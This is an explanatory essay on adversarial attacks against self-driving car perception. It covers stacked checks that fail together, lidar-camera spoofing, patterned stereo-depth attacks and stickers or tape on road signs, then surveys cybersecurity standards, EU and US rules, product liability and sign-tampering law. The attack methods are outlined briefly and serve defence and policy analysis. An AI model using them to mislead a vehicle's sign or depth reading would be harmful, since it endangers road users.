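Suppose that 1,000 cars meet a forged sign, and that the first check in each car misses the forgery 10% of the time. It lets through 100 false labels. A second check also has a 10% miss rate. The number that gets past both depends on how the second check does on those 100 cases:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

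A second check helps less when it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose each check misses 10% of forged signs, so the first misses 100 out of 1,000. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the second misses 10 of those 100, and one forged sign in 100 gets through. If half of the first check's misses come from glare that makes the second check fail too, the second misses those 50 and 10% of the other 50, so 55 get through. If both checks use the same camera and the same network, they may fail together every time, in which case all 100 get through and the second check adds nothing.

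An attacker can look for an input that gets past both checks, as in the attack on cheque software. Failure rates from ordinary driving don't rule out such an input.

Different sensors seem more likely to fail separately than two networks that share a camera. However, the survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes attacks that fool two sensors at once. In one, the attacker creates false readings in a car's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and keeps them consistent with the camera images. Researchers tested this attack on five models that combine the two sensors. Others have made patches that hide a person from ordinary and infrared cameras at the same time.

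Depth sensing has a similar weakness. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes tests on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views from two lenses. The software has to match each point in one view with the same point in the other. Regular stripes or squares look alike, so it can easily match the wrong ones. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking.

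This attack corrupts the depth estimate that a carmaker might have used to catch a phantom object in the camera picture. A fence can have the same effect without an attacker. The researchers found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, so replacing one stereo system with another might not help. The announcement gives no success rates. In simulations and on a real vehicle, the team tested software changes that recognise repeated patterns and avoid the wrong match. The study shows that the depth estimate can fail, but it did not test whether this can happen at the same time as a sign is mislabelled.

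### What the rules ask of carmakers

Some rules name inputs designed to mislead a model, while others cover them only by implication.

| Rule | What it is | How it treats misleading inputs |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Conditions for approving a vehicle's cybersecurity, binding where countries apply it | Names false data and interference with sensors, but not altered road signs |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary standard for cybersecurity engineering in vehicles | Implies them |
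| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard for hazards that arise without a fault | Covers damaged signs, but leaves attacks to security standards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification for the safety of AI in vehicles | Implies them as part of robustness |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law on high-risk AI systems | Names adversarial examples, but reaches cars only indirectly |
| US vehicle cybersecurity guidance | Advice from the road-safety agency NHTSA | Names altered road signs |
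| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Voluntary terminology | Names evasion, its term for attacks on a finished model's inputs |

Under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system to get a vehicle type approved. The manufacturer has to assess and reduce the risks, test the result, and watch for attacks after the cars are on the road. In the EU, this has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, and they have to pass security requirements on to suppliers whose parts could introduce a risk. A carmaker that buys its sign reader from a camera company is therefore still responsible for it.

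An annex to the regulation lists threats and countermeasures. Countries voted in June 2023 to improve its explanations and examples of spoofing, meaning false messages or data that a vehicle treats as real, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a database of vehicle rules. If the listed countermeasures don't deal with a risk that a manufacturer has identified, it must use another suitable one, so the list's omission of road signs does not excuse the manufacturer from considering them. It is arguable, however, whether the regulation covers a sticker on a public sign, which never touches the car, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical and electronic components.

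Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers assess risk by asking what harm an attack could do to safety, money, operation or privacy, and how feasible it is. Feasibility can depend on the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. Designing a pattern for an unknown sign reader might be rated difficult. Putting a strip of tape on a "3" is rated easy once somebody has published the result, so a maker has to revise its assessment when new research appears.

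ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed but misinterpret their surroundings. Engineers applying it look for conditions that could trigger such errors, like low sun or a dirty sign, and test how the car responds. Graffiti on a stop sign falls under this standard, but the same paint in a pattern calculated to cause a misreading is a security problem under ISO/SAE 21434. The two cases can't be distinguished from the camera image, and a company that assigns the standards to separate teams could easily end up with neither team handling altered signs.

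ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this safety work to machine learning. Makers who follow it set safety requirements for the model and its training data, gather evidence that the model meets them, and keep checking the model in use. The specification mainly addresses errors and weaknesses in the AI itself. None of these documents sets a pass mark, such as the share of attacked signs a car must read correctly.

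In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, with no federal approval like that under Regulation 155. Hunton's *NHTSA publishes final cybersecurity best practices*, a law firm's summary, describes NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) as non-binding, but its wording is more specific than the UN regulation's. Under item G.6, quoted in Upstream's *NHTSA Updates US Cybersecurity Guidelines for Vehicles*, makers should consider "road sign modification" and the "excitation of machine learning false positives". NHTSA can still order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the maker followed the advice.

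NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives regulators, makers and courts common names for attacks and known countermeasures, though it has no legal force. For evasion attacks, it highlights adversarial training, formal proofs and randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an image. According to the taxonomy, each of these reduces accuracy or requires more computation. Because a government agency has catalogued these attacks, a maker would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about them.

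### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure in a way that suits their risks. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples, which the article defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars. The Act exempts vehicles that need type approval, along with aircraft and ships, from most of its rules for high-risk systems. Instead, it amends the EU's vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules for AI safety components. Article 15 can therefore apply to a sign reader only through a future vehicle rule, and the Commission will decide how much of the article to include.

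The article applies directly to some other systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic, which could cover software that controls a city's traffic signals. The Act as adopted in 2024 also applies its full requirements to many medical devices, so a model that reads mammograms would have to resist altered images. A weapon detector at a school does not clearly fit any of the listed uses.

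The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. No direct duty for cars begins on either date.

### Who pays when someone is hurt

Suppose a car misreads a stop sign with stickers on it and hits a cyclist. The person who put up the stickers is to blame, but the cyclist may never find out who that was. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, makes it easier to claim against the manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older cars remain under the 1985 rules.

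The new law treats software, including AI, as a product. The cyclist has to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A car is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider any safety-related cybersecurity requirements. If the maker refuses to disclose evidence when the court orders it to, the court will presume a defect. That could matter a great deal here, because nobody outside the company can inspect the sign reader.

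If a defect in the car contributed to the injury, the maker can't reduce what it owes the injured person on the grounds that someone else put stickers on the sign. It may try to recover the money from whoever placed them. A maker that still controls the car's software can also be liable for missing security updates.

Under the directive, a maker isn't liable for every successful attack. A court could decide that no sign reader can withstand every pattern and that the car was as safe as people could expect. In most member states, a maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Researchers have published attacks on stop signs since 2017, so that defence looks weak if the attacker used ordinary stickers, but stronger if the method was new. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial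 loss, so it would not compensate someone whose bank misread a cheque or who was wrongly fined because of a camera error.

### Laws against tampering with signs

Tampering with road signs was illegal long before cars could read them, so a prosecutor usually doesn't have to explain neural networks. California's Vehicle Code forbids anyone without authority from defacing or removing an official sign, or attaching any material to it, including a sticker designed to fool a classifier. Florida also forbids altering, defacing, knocking down or removing official traffic signs.

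These laws apply less clearly to attacks that leave the sign untouched. California also bans unofficial signs that imitate official ones, which probably covers a printed stop sign on a fence. The ban may not cover a poster that looks like street art to people but that a detector classifies as a speed limit sign, because the law was written with human readers in mind. It is similarly unclear whether the law covers a projector or an infrared display in front of a sign.

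In Britain, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a crime to interfere with traffic equipment, directly or indirectly, or to place something on or over a road, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The maximum sentence is seven years. Most people would see no danger in a few black stickers that leave the word STOP readable. But the court must also consider what the accused knew, so someone who had tested the pattern on a sign reader would find it hard to claim they were unaware of the danger.
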